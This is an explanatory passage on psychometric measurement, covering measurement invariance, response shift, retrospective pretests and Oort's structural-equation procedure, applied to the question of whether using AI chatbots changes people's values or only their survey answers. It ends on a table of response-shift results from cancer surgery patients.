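# Detecting whether an AI changed people or only changed how they answer questions

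## The problem and the measurement model behind it

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, quality of life or personal values. Its usual instrument is a battery, a set of questions or statements, called items, that people answer on a numbered scale. Researchers treat the answers as signs of a latent trait, the underlying value or attitude. Those who study whether AI systems alter human values mostly work this way too. They compare people's answers before and after using an AI, or the answers of users and non-users, and then have to decide whether a difference in the answers reflects a difference in the people.

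A person might rate the item "it is important to be successful" 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 before a month of conversations with a chatbot, and 5 afterward.

Success may matter more to her than it did. It may matter just as much as before, but a month of comparing herself with new people has changed what she counts as a 5. She may now take "success" to mean, for example, doing work she is proud of, when she used to take it to mean earning well. She may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. Or the rating may be noise, and she would have given a 4 the next morning.

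Answers to questions like this are very noisy. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, looked at Americans who answered the same political questions in January and June 1980. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, even with seven-point scales collapsed into three positions and an "unsure", and about 30 per cent would have matched by chance. Basic values are not obviously steadier. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The importance people gave to achievement, the kind of value that "successful" belongs to, correlated at 0.47 between 2008 and 2009 and at 0.41 between 2008 and 2020, where 1 would mean that everybody kept their place in the ranking. If values had only drifted gradually, the correlation should have fallen much less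 in one year than in twelve. Most of the fall had already happened after one year, which suggests that a good part of it is short-lived variation in the answers.

Averaging over many people removes most of this random error because upward and downward slips cancel. But a study that recruits people because they scored low will include many who happened to answer low that day. Their next answers will tend to be higher even without any real change, which is called regression to the mean. Averaging also doesn't remove the effects of a new way of using the scale, a new understanding of the question, or a wish to please, if these push most people in the same direction.

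So whether people changed and whether their answers changed are separate matters, and every combination of the two can occur:

| | Answers changed | Answers did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **People changed** | The value moved and the ratings followed. | The value moved, but a shift in how people answer hid it. |
| **People did not change** | The ratings moved because of scale use, wording, expectations or noise. | Nothing moved. |

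Survey answers can change without a change in people's values. A familiar possible example comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's four-item battery, which sorts respondents into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who care more about freedom and self-expression. One of the four items is the goal of "fighting rising prices". Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, reports that when other researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A survey that kept the same wording through a recession could therefore show a shift in values when only the economy had changed.

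The opposite error, missing a real change, is harder to notice because nothing in the data points to it. Someone may become more ambitious while her standard for ambition rises too, so she still rates herself 4. "No change" in a published result also often means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and a small, noisy study is likely to produce that result even if people changed. An equivalence test is more demanding because it checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. But the test only compares people's answers, so a study can pass it and still miss a change in the people themselves.

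### The measurement equation

Psychometricians write the link between trait and answer as an equation:

answer to item j = intercept of item j + loading of item j × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose trait is at zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises for each unit of the trait. The error is everything else that affected this person's answer on this occasion, and it averages to zero. Nobody can observe the trait directly, so its zero point and unit are conventions. A convenient choice is to set zero at the group's average trait level at the first measurement.

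The possible explanations for the woman's answers after using the chatbot involve different terms of the equation. If success matters more to her, the trait has risen. If she uses the scale differently, the intercept changes. If she understands the word differently, the loading changes, or the item reflects a different trait altogether. Noise is part of the error term. A wish to please the researchers, if many people share it, also changes the intercept. Because both this wish and a new way of using the scale change the intercept, a shift in it shows that something other than the trait affected the answers, but not what it was.

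With enough people the errors drop out of the average, and the mean answer to an item is its intercept plus its loading times the average trait. Write that down for both occasions and subtract. If the loading has stayed the same, the result is short:

change in mean = change in intercept + loading × change in average trait

If the loading has changed as well, adding and subtracting the old loading times the new trait average splits the difference into three parts:

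change in mean = change in intercept + change in loading × new trait average + old loading × change in trait average

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) gives this decomposition and credits it to the psychometrician Frans Oort. Only the last part of the decomposition counts as true change.

Schwartz defines achievement as "personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards" and lists "successful" and "ambitious" among the items that represent it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "successful" has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 1.0, and "ambitious" has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.5. If the average trait level is zero at the first measurement, the two items' means start at 4.0 and 3.5.

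| What happened before the second measurement | Change in trait | Change in intercept, "successful" | Change in intercept, "ambitious" | New mean, "successful" | New mean, "ambitious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value rose | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Only answers to "successful" shifted | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| The value rose and "successful" shifted | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
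| The value rose and a shift in "successful" hid it | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Answers to both items shifted, in proportion to their loadings | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A researcher who had used only "successful" would see 4.6 in four of these five cases and could not tell them apart. "Ambitious" helps if it is an anchor item, one that researchers assume works the same way both times. If its mean rose from 3.5 to 3.7 and its loading is 0.5, that implies the trait rose by 0.4. This should raise "successful" by 0.4, but it rose by 0.6, so the other 0.2 comes from a change in how the item works rather than in the value.

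All of this depends on the anchor. In the bottom row nobody's values have changed, but the two means are the same as in the top row, so no analysis of these two means can tell the cases apart. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* makes the same point about a questionnaire for psychiatric outpatients, where a shift that affects every item equally is counted as a change in the trait.

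A changed loading can produce the same means as a changed intercept, but it also changes the covariance between items, which is how answers vary together across people. Suppose the trait rises by 0.4 while the loading of "successful" goes from 1.0 to 1.5. The mean of "successful" rises by 1.5 × 0.4, which is 0.6 again, and "ambitious" again ends at 3.7. These are the same means as in the third row of the table, where an intercept had moved. The covariance of two items is the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait, so with a variance of 1 it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas a changed intercept leaves it at 0.5. Greater variance in the trait would also raise the covariance, and ruling that out takes more items. This example uses two items to keep the arithmetic short, but a one-trait model on its own needs at least three to estimate the loadings.

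### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same level of a latent trait give the same expected answers, regardless of their group, their treatment or when they are measured. Two groups can still score very differently on an invariant battery, and invariance means that the difference can be interpreted as a difference in the trait. Each successive level of invariance requires more of the equation to be equal across groups, treatments or times.

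Configural invariance requires only that the same items go with the same trait on both occasions. The loadings, intercepts and error variances may all differ, so comparisons between the occasions are not safe. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which means that one unit of the trait moves each answer by the same amount before and after. A researcher can then compare how the trait relates to other things (strictly, its covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients), for instance whether achievement falls with age as steeply among chatbot users as among everyone else. She still can't compare averages, because an intercept could have moved. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which makes averages of the trait comparable. A claim such as "after a month with the chatbot, people valued success more" therefore needs scalar invariance or some substitute for it. Strict invariance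 adds equal error variances, but comparing averages does not require it and most applied researchers skip it.

The standard way to test the levels is to fit a multi-group factor model, which applies the equation to both groups at once. The software finds the intercepts, loadings and trait averages whose implied item means and covariances are closest to the observed ones. The analyst first requires only the pattern to be the same in both groups, then also the loadings, then also the intercepts. Adding a constraint cannot improve the fit, so she accepts each one if it worsens the fit very little. When the two groups are the same people at two times, she also lets the errors of each repeated item correlate, since a person who reads a question oddly in March will probably read it oddly in April.

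In the case where only answers to "successful" shifted, the mean is 4.6 for "successful" and 3.5 for "ambitious". If the model holds both intercepts fixed, it can explain the shift only as a change in the trait. A rise of 0.6 in the trait would fit "successful" but predict too high a mean for "ambitious", while no rise would fit "ambitious" but predict too low a mean for "successful". If both misses count equally, the best compromise is a rise of 0.48, which implies means of 4.48 and 3.74. Neither matches the observed mean, and freeing the intercept of "successful" removes the misfit. An analyst who fitted only the constrained model would report that people had come to value success more, by 0.48 units, when their values had not changed. *Measurement invariance, the lack thereof, and modeling change* (Edwards, Houts and Wirth, 2017) uses simulated data to show how wrongly assuming invariance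 damages both scores and the conclusions drawn from them.

The limit on how much worse the fit can get is partly a matter of convention. The older criterion is the chi-square difference test, which checks whether the loss of fit is statistically significant, but in large samples it rejects constraints over trivial discrepancies. Many analysts now use the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, and tolerate a drop of about 0.01. Survey data rarely meet either criterion for full invariance, so analysts commonly settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items keep equal loadings and intercepts and the rest may vary. Leitgöb and colleagues report disagreement over whether two items are enough. A few studies found that they were not, while a later and more detailed simulation found that partial invariance worked well under a range of conditions. They also cite a 2014 review which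 found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences checked invariance before comparing.

The same machinery covers an experiment that compares people who used a chatbot with people who did not. Here the analyst can add a term to the equation:

answer to item j = intercept + loading × trait + direct effect of the treatment on item j + error

If the direct effect is not zero, two people with the same level of the trait give different answers because one of them had the treatment. This is called differential item functioning (DIF), and researchers have developed statistics to detect it item by item. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that all the direct effects are zero, so that the treatment affects answers only through the trait. Any study that treats a difference in questionnaire scores as a difference in values relies on this assumption, usually without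 stating it.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976, before the relevant statistics were in common use, Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change. They were writing about organisation development, the practice of running programmes to change how a workplace functions and judging them by questionnaires given before and after. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions in full. Alpha change is movement along a fixed scale. Beta change occurs when respondents have recalibrated some of the intervals on the scale. Gamma change is "a redefinition or reconceptualization of some domain".

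Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) distinguish three types of change in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*. If an employee rates a behaviour 2 before a training course and rates the identical behaviour 3 afterwards, that is beta change. If "peer leadership" means something different to her after the course, that is gamma change, and subtracting the ratings is close to meaningless. Any change that remains after a researcher has excluded both is alpha change.

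Health researchers later arrived at a similar scheme, which they call response shift. Response shift is a change in what a person's answers mean, and it alters scores in a way that change in the latent trait does not explain. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) illustrates three forms. An example of recalibration is a patient who rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, and then has renal colic. Afterwards he rates the same back pain 3 because he can now imagine worse pain. Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a concept matter to the person. After a disabling car crash, for example, social life may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the concept includes. Someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion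 as a matter of mental health, having previously considered it a physical complaint.

Oort tied these terms to the levels of invariance, and the two vocabularies line up roughly as follows:

| Term from 1976 | Response shift term | What moves in the equation | Level that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha change | None: true change | The average trait | None |
| Beta change | Recalibration | Intercepts | Scalar |
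| No separate term | Reprioritisation | Size of the loadings | Metric |
| Gamma change | Reconceptualisation | Which items go with which trait | Configural |

The correspondence is only rough because researchers have never settled on what the labels mean. Golembiewski and Billingsley admitted in 1980 that they could not specify what would count as beta change under their own statistical procedure. Schmitt's 1982 procedure treats unequal loadings as a sign of beta change, whereas Oort would treat them as a sign of reprioritisation. Recalibration can also appear outside the intercepts. Bedeian and colleagues distinguish a scale that shifts up or down as a whole from one that stretches, so that the step from 3 to 4 becomes longer. In Oort's scheme, stretching can show in the error variances as well as the means.

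Schmitt and colleagues applied three procedures to the same data, ratings that 110 psychology students gave their instructor early in the course and again around the first exam. One procedure used a retrospective pretest, or then-test, in which people rate after an intervention how things were before it. Two of the procedures gave reasonably similar results about what had changed, but the third gave different ones. Researchers now look for response shift more systematically, but whether they find "beta change" or "recalibration" still depends on the method they use.

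The scheme has a further complication for research on values that studies of workplaces and patients could mostly ignore. Response shift is largely a nuisance to a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment improved someone's quality of life. But Vanier and colleagues describe reprioritisation as a change in the respondent's values. If a month with a chatbot leaves a woman caring less about admiration and more about competence, or thinking of success as something other than money, she has changed, arguably in a more interesting way than if her answer had moved from 4 to 5. Bedeian and colleagues noted that gamma change may be the whole purpose of a training programme. Recalibration, a wish to please and noise change only the answers, whereas reprioritisation and reconceptualisation may be changes in the person, even though they spoil the comparison of scores just as thoroughly.

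### What an underlying value is

So far the trait has been a term in an equation, and it is fair to ask whether it corresponds to anything in a person. Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values is the basis for much of the survey work, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns a particular thing, such as a policy or a product. An underlying value in this sense is a disposition, a tendency that shows across situations and over time. A rating that rises on the afternoon of a chatbot conversation and is back at its earlier level a week later does not show a changed disposition, even if the person answered honestly.

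There is evidence that people have such tendencies. The Dutch correlations are far from 1, but pure improvisation would not obviously produce a correlation of 0.41 after twelve years. Individuals' whole rankings of values were even more stable, with an average correlation of 0.61 between 2008 and 2020. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that a value is generally much more stable in people who consider it highly important.

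The rival view is that people mostly make up an answer on the spot when a researcher questions them, rather than looking up a stored position. Zaller and Feldman argued that a typical citizen holds a mix of partly conflicting considerations about any issue and answers from a sample of those that come most easily to mind. In their best-known example, a Cold War experiment, interviewers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37 per cent agreed. Among those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia, 73 per cent agreed. It is hard to say which figure reflected the true attitude, and Zaller and Feldman's view implies that no such attitude existed.

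Norbert Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, goes further and argues that stable judgments don't require stored attitudes either. People who consult similar information on two occasions will reach similar judgments, and information they use often comes to mind more easily the next time. He also notes that strongly held attitudes resist open persuasion, but question order affects them at least as much as weak ones. His explanation is that people scrutinise a message from someone who wants to convince them, whereas a thought prompted by an earlier question feels like their own. If he is right, a chatbot that raises certain ideas while helping with a task might change answers on the next questionnaire more than one that argues, and might do so without any lasting effect.

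Schwarz quotes a reply from Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, who defend the view that attitudes are dispositions. They say answers reflect both the attitude and the setting, so they vary around an average, which is the attitude. This is the measurement equation in words, with the setting in the error term. Schwarz answers that fitting a latent variable doesn't prove a disposition exists, because similar answers to several items could equally come from similar thoughts at the time of answering. He concludes that no critical experiment can settle the matter, and he prefers the theory that people construct attitudes when asked because it is simpler. One middle position comes from the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau, who kept the idea that people sample from their beliefs when they answer but identified the attitude with the store of beliefs they sample from.

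The dispute is mainly about attitudes, and basic values may be more stable. Still, someone rating the importance of success has to think of something, and it may be whatever she and the chatbot discussed that morning. Under either theory, a single questionnaire straight after the conversation is weak evidence about her values. If she gave the higher rating again months later, in another setting, and had taken the harder job in the meantime, neither side would attribute the rating to how she filled in the form. Schwarz would say that similar considerations keep coming to her mind, and Eagly and Chaiken would say that her attitude has changed.

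## The Air Force workshop that seemed to make people more dogmatic

In the 1970s the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force communication skills workshop that was partly meant to make participants less dogmatic. But participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it, as though the training had made them worse.

Howard's team then interviewed the participants, who said the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been before it. Someone who thinks of herself as open-minded might rate her dogmatism 2 out of 7 on the first morning. If she then learns that dismissing other people's reasons without hearing them out is dogmatic, she may recognise the habit in herself and answer 3 at the end, even if she has started to drop it. Howard's team saw this as a change of standard, or recalibration, though it could also be seen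 as a change in her concept of dogmatism.

### The five studies

The workshop was the first of five studies that Howard, Ralph and colleagues published together in 1979. Nimon and Allen (2007) summarise all five in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*.

For the second study, the team repeated the workshop evaluation with two groups. One group rated its dogmatism before and after the workshop, as usual. The other waited until the end to rate both how dogmatic they were now and how dogmatic they had been before. The first group showed no change, while 71 per cent of the second reported becoming less dogmatic, a statistically significant difference (chi-square = 11.17, p < 0.001). The two groups' ratings of their current dogmatism did not differ significantly, so the disagreement came from the "before" ratings. Participants' written comments also fitted the retrospective ratings, but this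 is weak support because the comments came from the same people looking back on the same workshop.

The third study added a measure that did not depend on self-ratings. The researchers recruited women who scored "highly feminine" on the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, a questionnaire about traits that people stereotype as masculine or feminine. They randomly assigned the women to groups that taught skills stereotyped as masculine or to a control group. Before and after the training, the women responded aloud to eight taped situations, and the researchers coded what they said. Of twelve comparisons between trained and untrained women, four were statistically significant with the ordinary pretest and eight with the retrospective pretest. The coded responses also correlated more closely with the retrospective estimates of change than with the ordinary ones.

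The pretest and the retrospective pretest differed significantly among the trained women but not among the controls, so the difference can't just come from people's memories of themselves drifting over time. But the controls had no reason to think they had improved, so the result would be the same if the trained women had rated their earlier selves worse because they believed the training had worked.

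A fourth study used additional questionnaires and found the same pattern. The fifth followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student held a half-hour interview with a volunteer client before and after the course, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings showed a significant improvement, and so did the students' self-ratings when compared with their retrospective pretests. The ordinary comparison showed no overall effect. The researchers then asked the students to recall the ratings they had given at the start. On average, the students recalled them almost exactly, and the recalled ratings differed significantly from the retrospective ones. So the students remembered their first answers but now thought they were wrong, and many explained why.

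This is good evidence that an ordinary pretest can miss a real improvement. It is weaker evidence that the retrospective pretest is accurate, because a method that always exaggerates improvement will also be right whenever a course works. The correlations in the third study are more informative, since they depend on the women who improved more also reporting more improvement. Howard's team still advised caution about them, because the difference between two noisy ratings can be very unreliable.

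### Why a control group does not remove the error

A randomised control group is the usual remedy for misleading before-and-after comparisons. It removes whatever affects both groups alike, such as events in the news, practice with the questionnaire or regression to the mean. It does not remove the effect of a new standard that comes from the treatment, because only the treated group learns it.

Random assignment gives the two groups, on average, the same trait level and the same intercepts in the measurement equation before treatment. The treatment can then change either or both. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect, but it doesn't separate the change in the trait from the change in the intercepts.

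Craig (2002), in *Implicit Theories and Beta Change in Longitudinal Evaluations of Training Effectiveness*, studied ratings of managers who had been through a leadership programme. His results suggested that standards or meaning changed only for content the training had covered, though not for all of it. Standards also shifted in ratings by the managers' superiors, who had taken part in the follow-up to the training, so using a boss's ratings instead of self-ratings doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A chatbot experiment could have the same problem. Someone who spends a month discussing fairness with the chatbot may come away with a stricter idea of what counts as fair, while people in the control group keep their old one.

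### The retrospective pretest step by step

Researchers had used retrospective pretests since the early 1950s, at first because nobody had measured people beforehand, as in a study of how racially mixed housing affected prejudice. Howard instead used them to get people to judge their past and present selves by the same standard.

In the full version of the method, participants rate themselves before the intervention and again after it. Then they answer the same questions once more about how they were before, using what they understand now. They are not trying to reproduce their old answers. The researcher subtracts the retrospective pretest from the posttest to estimate the change, and compares the two "before" ratings to estimate the response shift. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 7, that a dogmatism workshop produces these means:

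| | Pretest | Retrospective pretest | Posttest | Posttest minus pretest | Posttest minus retrospective pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop group | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Control group | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The workshop made people half a point more dogmatic by the ordinary comparison and a whole point less dogmatic by the retrospective one. If Howard's reading is right and the loading is 1, the intercept rose by 1.5 while the trait fell by 1.0, which produces the observed rise of 0.5. The control group's change was zero, so subtracting it alters neither estimate and can't show which is right.

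Howard's reading depends on participants using the same standard for both answers and accurately remembering what they were like. Otherwise, the same table could have another explanation. Suppose the workshop made nobody less dogmatic and only taught a slightly stricter standard, which raised people's ratings of their own dogmatism by 0.5. Participants with accurate memories would now rate their earlier selves 3.5, the same as their present selves. But if they assume that a workshop on dogmatism must have helped them, they may rate their earlier selves 4.5. This would produce the same table without the improvement of 1.0 having happened.

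Some evaluators skip the ordinary pretest and ask both questions at the end. This takes one survey instead of two, but they can't check whether the two "before" ratings would differ. Nimon and Allen describe the version that keeps the pretest. They note that some researchers recommend reporting both estimates of change, and that interviewing participants about any gap helps.

One alternative is an informed pretest, in which researchers explain the concept before people rate themselves, so that nobody has to rely on memory. Howard and two colleagues tried this in 1979 with a short talk on assertiveness, and it did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's self-ratings. In *The retrospective pretest and the role of pretest information in evaluative studies* (1992), researchers divided 39 students enrolled in a group management course among three conditions: information about the course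 beforehand, no information, and a waiting list. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the informed students gave somewhat lower ratings, but with about 13 people in each condition this could easily be noise. A more basic problem is that a brief explanation may not change the standard people use to rate themselves, and one long enough to do so may begin to change the people, in which case the pretest no longer measures how they were before the treatment.

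### Objections to looking back

The most obvious problem is memory. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015), Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions about their quality of life, around the start of radiotherapy and again on its last day, typically about six weeks later. At the second interview, the patients also answered retrospective versions of the questions. In 102 of 162 retrospective answers, patients had a different period in mind than at the first interview, described their condition differently, or both. One 78-year-old man, asked whether his illness or treatment had interfered with his social life in the week before the first interview, answered by thinking of the time before his diagnosis.

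Patients did not always use the same standard, even for two ratings they gave on the same day. The researchers counted 83 differences in standards of comparison between the posttest and the retrospective pretest, against 70 between the ordinary pretest and the posttest. Some of these differences are debatable. One woman compared her present life with her life before cancer, and her earlier life with the present. The researchers counted this as a change of standard but conceded that she might be doing what the retrospective question asks.

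Some patients also seemed to infer their past from their present instead of remembering it. Psychologists call the belief behind such an inference an implicit theory of change. A person who has taken an assertiveness course, and thinks such courses work, may conclude that she must have been less assertive before. Social desirability, the wish to give answers that others will approve of, can also lead people to overstate their improvement. *The Retrospective Pretest*, a defence of the method for practitioners, concedes that participants may want to show that they learned something so that the people running the workshop look good. Participants may also want to feel that a course was worth giving up several weekends for, and the easiest way to create an improvement is to lower the "before" rating.

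Nolte and colleagues (2009) tested the method statistically with 314 people who had taken courses in managing a chronic disease. If people use the same standard for the retrospective pretest and the posttest, tests of measurement invariance should find few items that work differently between the two. They should find more between the ordinary pretest and the posttest, because people's standards may have changed in between. Instead, 12 items failed in the retrospective comparison and only 4 in the ordinary one. Nolte's team concluded that the ordinary comparison was robust and showed little sign of response shift. They suspected that implicit theories of change, social desirability and faulty recall had damaged the retrospective answers.

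That seriously weakens the idea that a retrospective pretest is automatically the cleaner baseline. The participants' standards may still have changed, because an invariance test can miss a shift that affects all the items together. A course on an illness that people have lived with for years may also change their standards less than a workshop on a trait they had hardly thought about.

Asking about the past can alter what people say about the present. *The inclusion of 'then-test' questions in post-test questionnaires alters post-test responses* (2012) randomly assigned 949 participants in similar courses to one of three final questionnaires: a posttest alone, a posttest with questions asking directly about change, or a posttest with a retrospective pretest. On six of eight scales, people who received the retrospective pretest rated their present state significantly higher. Because assignment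 was random, the likely cause is the questionnaire, not the course. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) compared four designs and found that retrospective ratings had the most comparable validity in designs with separate surveys for the past and the present.

An ordinary pretest also has side effects. In an experiment with 37 hospital employees reported in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), taking a pretest clearly affected both the posttest and the retrospective ratings.

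Defenders of the method reply that it should be judged by its agreement with measures other than self-ratings, and Howard's results are not their only evidence. Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, found that retrospective estimates of change agreed better with an objective measure than ordinary ones did. They also found that response shift was smaller when the points on the answer scale had explicit descriptions, which suggests that better questions can partly correct the same problem. This defence is reasonable for skills, because a judge can watch an interview and rate it, but it is harder to apply to values, because no judge has a set of correct answers to compare them with.

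### Remembering one's values before AI

Balceraite, Vindaca and Usca (2026), in *Pedagogical Interaction and Social Values in Lifelong Learning*, studied retrospectively whether people's values had stayed stable as AI spread. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they surveyed 160 people in Latvia, recruited through social media. Respondents rated the importance of each of Schwartz's ten basic values from 1 to 10, once for the present and once as they remembered it from before 2022, when AI tools were not yet widely used. None of the ten ratings changed significantly. Security averaged 8.07 for the past and 8.12 for the present. Power rose the most, from 4.75 to 5.04 (p = 0.113).

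The paper concludes that people's core value system "remains highly stable" despite AI, but its methods section describes the design as capturing stability as people perceive it, not an objective record of their values over time. The data support only the narrower claim that, on average, these respondents did not think their priorities had moved much. That is still worth knowing, and Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues, despite their criticism, consider retrospective ratings useful for studying change as people experience it.

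The survey is weak evidence about the values themselves. Nobody measured these people before 2022, so we can't check their memories. People in training studies expect to have improved, which tends to exaggerate the change they report. When asked about their values, people may well expect to have stayed the same. Many think of their values as a fixed part of who they are, and few would enjoy reporting that a chatbot had altered them. Someone who has changed gradually over three years may assume that she always felt as she does now, and give the same rating for the past and the present.

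The results don't establish stability either. If we treat the test statistic for power as if it came from a comparison of means, the data are roughly compatible with anything from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.65, which is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper reports no equivalence test. Averages can also hide individual changes, because one person who came to care more about power can offset another who came to care less.

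Respondents gave only one rating per value at each point, so no anchor item could show whether the meaning of "power" or "security" had changed. The paper reports a high Cronbach's alpha for the ten ratings together, 0.91 for the past and 0.93 for the present. Alpha measures internal consistency, and is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. It doesn't measure whether people remembered correctly. Alphas this high are also a little odd, because some of the ten values conflict with each other in Schwartz's theory. Part of the consistency may come from some people using high numbers for everything.

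Even if the ratings had changed, the design would not connect the change to AI. The same years brought a pandemic, a war near Latvia and high inflation, and the analysis of values pools all respondents instead of comparing heavy users of AI with people who rarely use it. The sample was also 90 per cent women and highly educated, as the paper acknowledges.

Asking people what their values would be now if AI had never arrived may be no better than asking what their values were before it. In *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, Lam and Valencia (2019) compared participants' ratings of how they had been before an educational programme with their ratings of how they would be without it. The two were virtually identical. Lam and Valencia doubt that participants can tell these two states apart, and there is little reason to think that people who have lived through several years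 of AI would find it easier.

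## Cancer surgery patients whose standard of health changed

By 1991 many questionnaire studies had found that cancer patients rated their quality of life no lower than healthy people did. Longer interviews and the everyday experience of doctors and nurses indicated otherwise. Breetvelt and Van Dam (1991), in *Underreporting by cancer patients*, suggested that a life-threatening illness changes the standard by which people judge their lives. Someone who is worse off than a year ago may then give the same rating as before, so the questionnaire can completely miss a real fall in quality of life. They advised treating such answers with caution until someone found a tested solution.

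Another possible explanation for the ratings is that many patients really were about as content as other people, and the doctors were wrong to think otherwise.

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, proposed a theory of how such ratings come about. (Carolyn Schwartz is a health researcher, not the Schwartz of the ten basic values.) The process begins with a catalyst, a change in the person's health. She responds with mechanisms such as comparing herself with people who are worse off or reordering her goals. Which ones she uses depends partly on antecedents, stable characteristics such as her personality. The mechanisms may produce a response shift, meaning new standards, new values or a new idea of what a good life is, and this affects how good she thinks her life is. If she is still dissatisfied, she may repeat the process.

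Vanier and colleagues collected remarks by patients that illustrate this. One patient measured his recovery by golf and seems to have judged himself by a series of new standards. First he walked to the course, then he went round it collecting balls, and when he played nine holes he knew he "had made it". Another, whose priorities seem to have changed, had retired after falling ill and reported that "work is no longer my life, I am happier and no worse off".

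One weakness of the theory was that it counted reordering one's goals as a mechanism and a change in values as a response shift, although the two are hard to tell apart. In 2004, Carolyn Schwartz and Bruce Rapkin revised it by dividing answering into four parts: which experiences a person considers relevant, which of them she recalls, what she compares them with, and how she combines them into one answer. A change in what she compares them with corresponds to recalibration, for example, and a change in how she combines them corresponds to reprioritisation. Researchers can ask people about each part, but this again relies on people knowing how they reached their answers.

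### Oort's procedure

In 2005 Frans Oort turned the theory into a statistical procedure, which has become the most widely used statistical approach to response shift. It uses a structural equation model, here a version of the measurement equation with several traits and two occasions. Two equations describe the data:

μ = τ + Λκ

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

The first equation is the one for mean answers (μ) again, with τ for the intercepts, Λ for the loadings and κ for the trait averages. The second gives the variances and covariances of the answers (Σ) in terms of the loadings, the variances and covariances of the traits (Φ), and those of the errors (Θ). *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) describes the procedure in four steps.

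1. The analyst fits a model in which the same items go with the same traits on both occasions, but the loadings and intercepts can differ. At this stage she fixes the trait averages at zero both times. She has to, because a free intercept can absorb any change in an item's mean and so the data contain no information about whether the trait moved.
2. She requires the loadings and intercepts to be equal on both occasions. Now she can estimate the trait averages at the second measurement, because a change in the means has to come from the traits. If the fit is hardly any worse than in the first step, she has no evidence of response shift. If it is clearly worse, she looks for the cause.
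3. She lets one loading or intercept differ between the occasions, notes how much the fit improves, puts it back, and tries the next. She keeps the change that helps most and starts the search again.
4. With the detected shifts in the model, she compares the trait averages. What remains is the estimate of true change.

The overall test in the second step matters because the third step involves checking 36 candidates, and a few will probably look important by chance. Nine scales and three traits give nine intercepts and 27 possible loadings.

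The third step also requires judgment. In an example from Verdam and colleagues, a questionnaire measures social health partly through "family relations" and "friendships". Freeing either intercept may improve the fit by the same amount and make it unnecessary to free the other. The analyst then can't tell from the fit which answers shifted and has to decide which shift is more plausible, perhaps from how many of the patients are married. Verdam and colleagues recommend searching in several orders to see which shifts recur. They accept that two competent researchers may end up with different lists of shifts.

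### What changed in 170 patients

Oort, Mechteld Visser and Mirjam Sprangers first applied the procedure to 170 people newly diagnosed with cancer who were about to have major surgery. Of these, 52 had cervical cancer, 46 oesophageal, 43 pancreatic and 29 lung cancer. They filled in a general health survey and a fatigue questionnaire before the operation and three months after it. The researchers treated the nine resulting scales as signs of three traits: physical health, mental health and general fitness.

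*The Impact of Response Shift on the Assessment of Change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2017) used these data to show how much of each change was response shift. It divided the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Higher scores mean better health on every scale, including those for pain and fatigue.

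| Scale | Observed change | Response shift | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | −0.51 | none found | −0.51 |
| Limits on daily roles from physical health | −0.28 | +0.19 (recalibration) | −0.47 |
| Bodily pain | −0.25 | +0.17 (recalibration) | −0.42 |
| Social functioning | −0.09 | −0.10 (reprioritisation) | +0.01 |
| General health | −0.01 | +0.14 (reconceptualisation) | −0.15 |
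| Mental health | +0.37 | none found | +0.37 |
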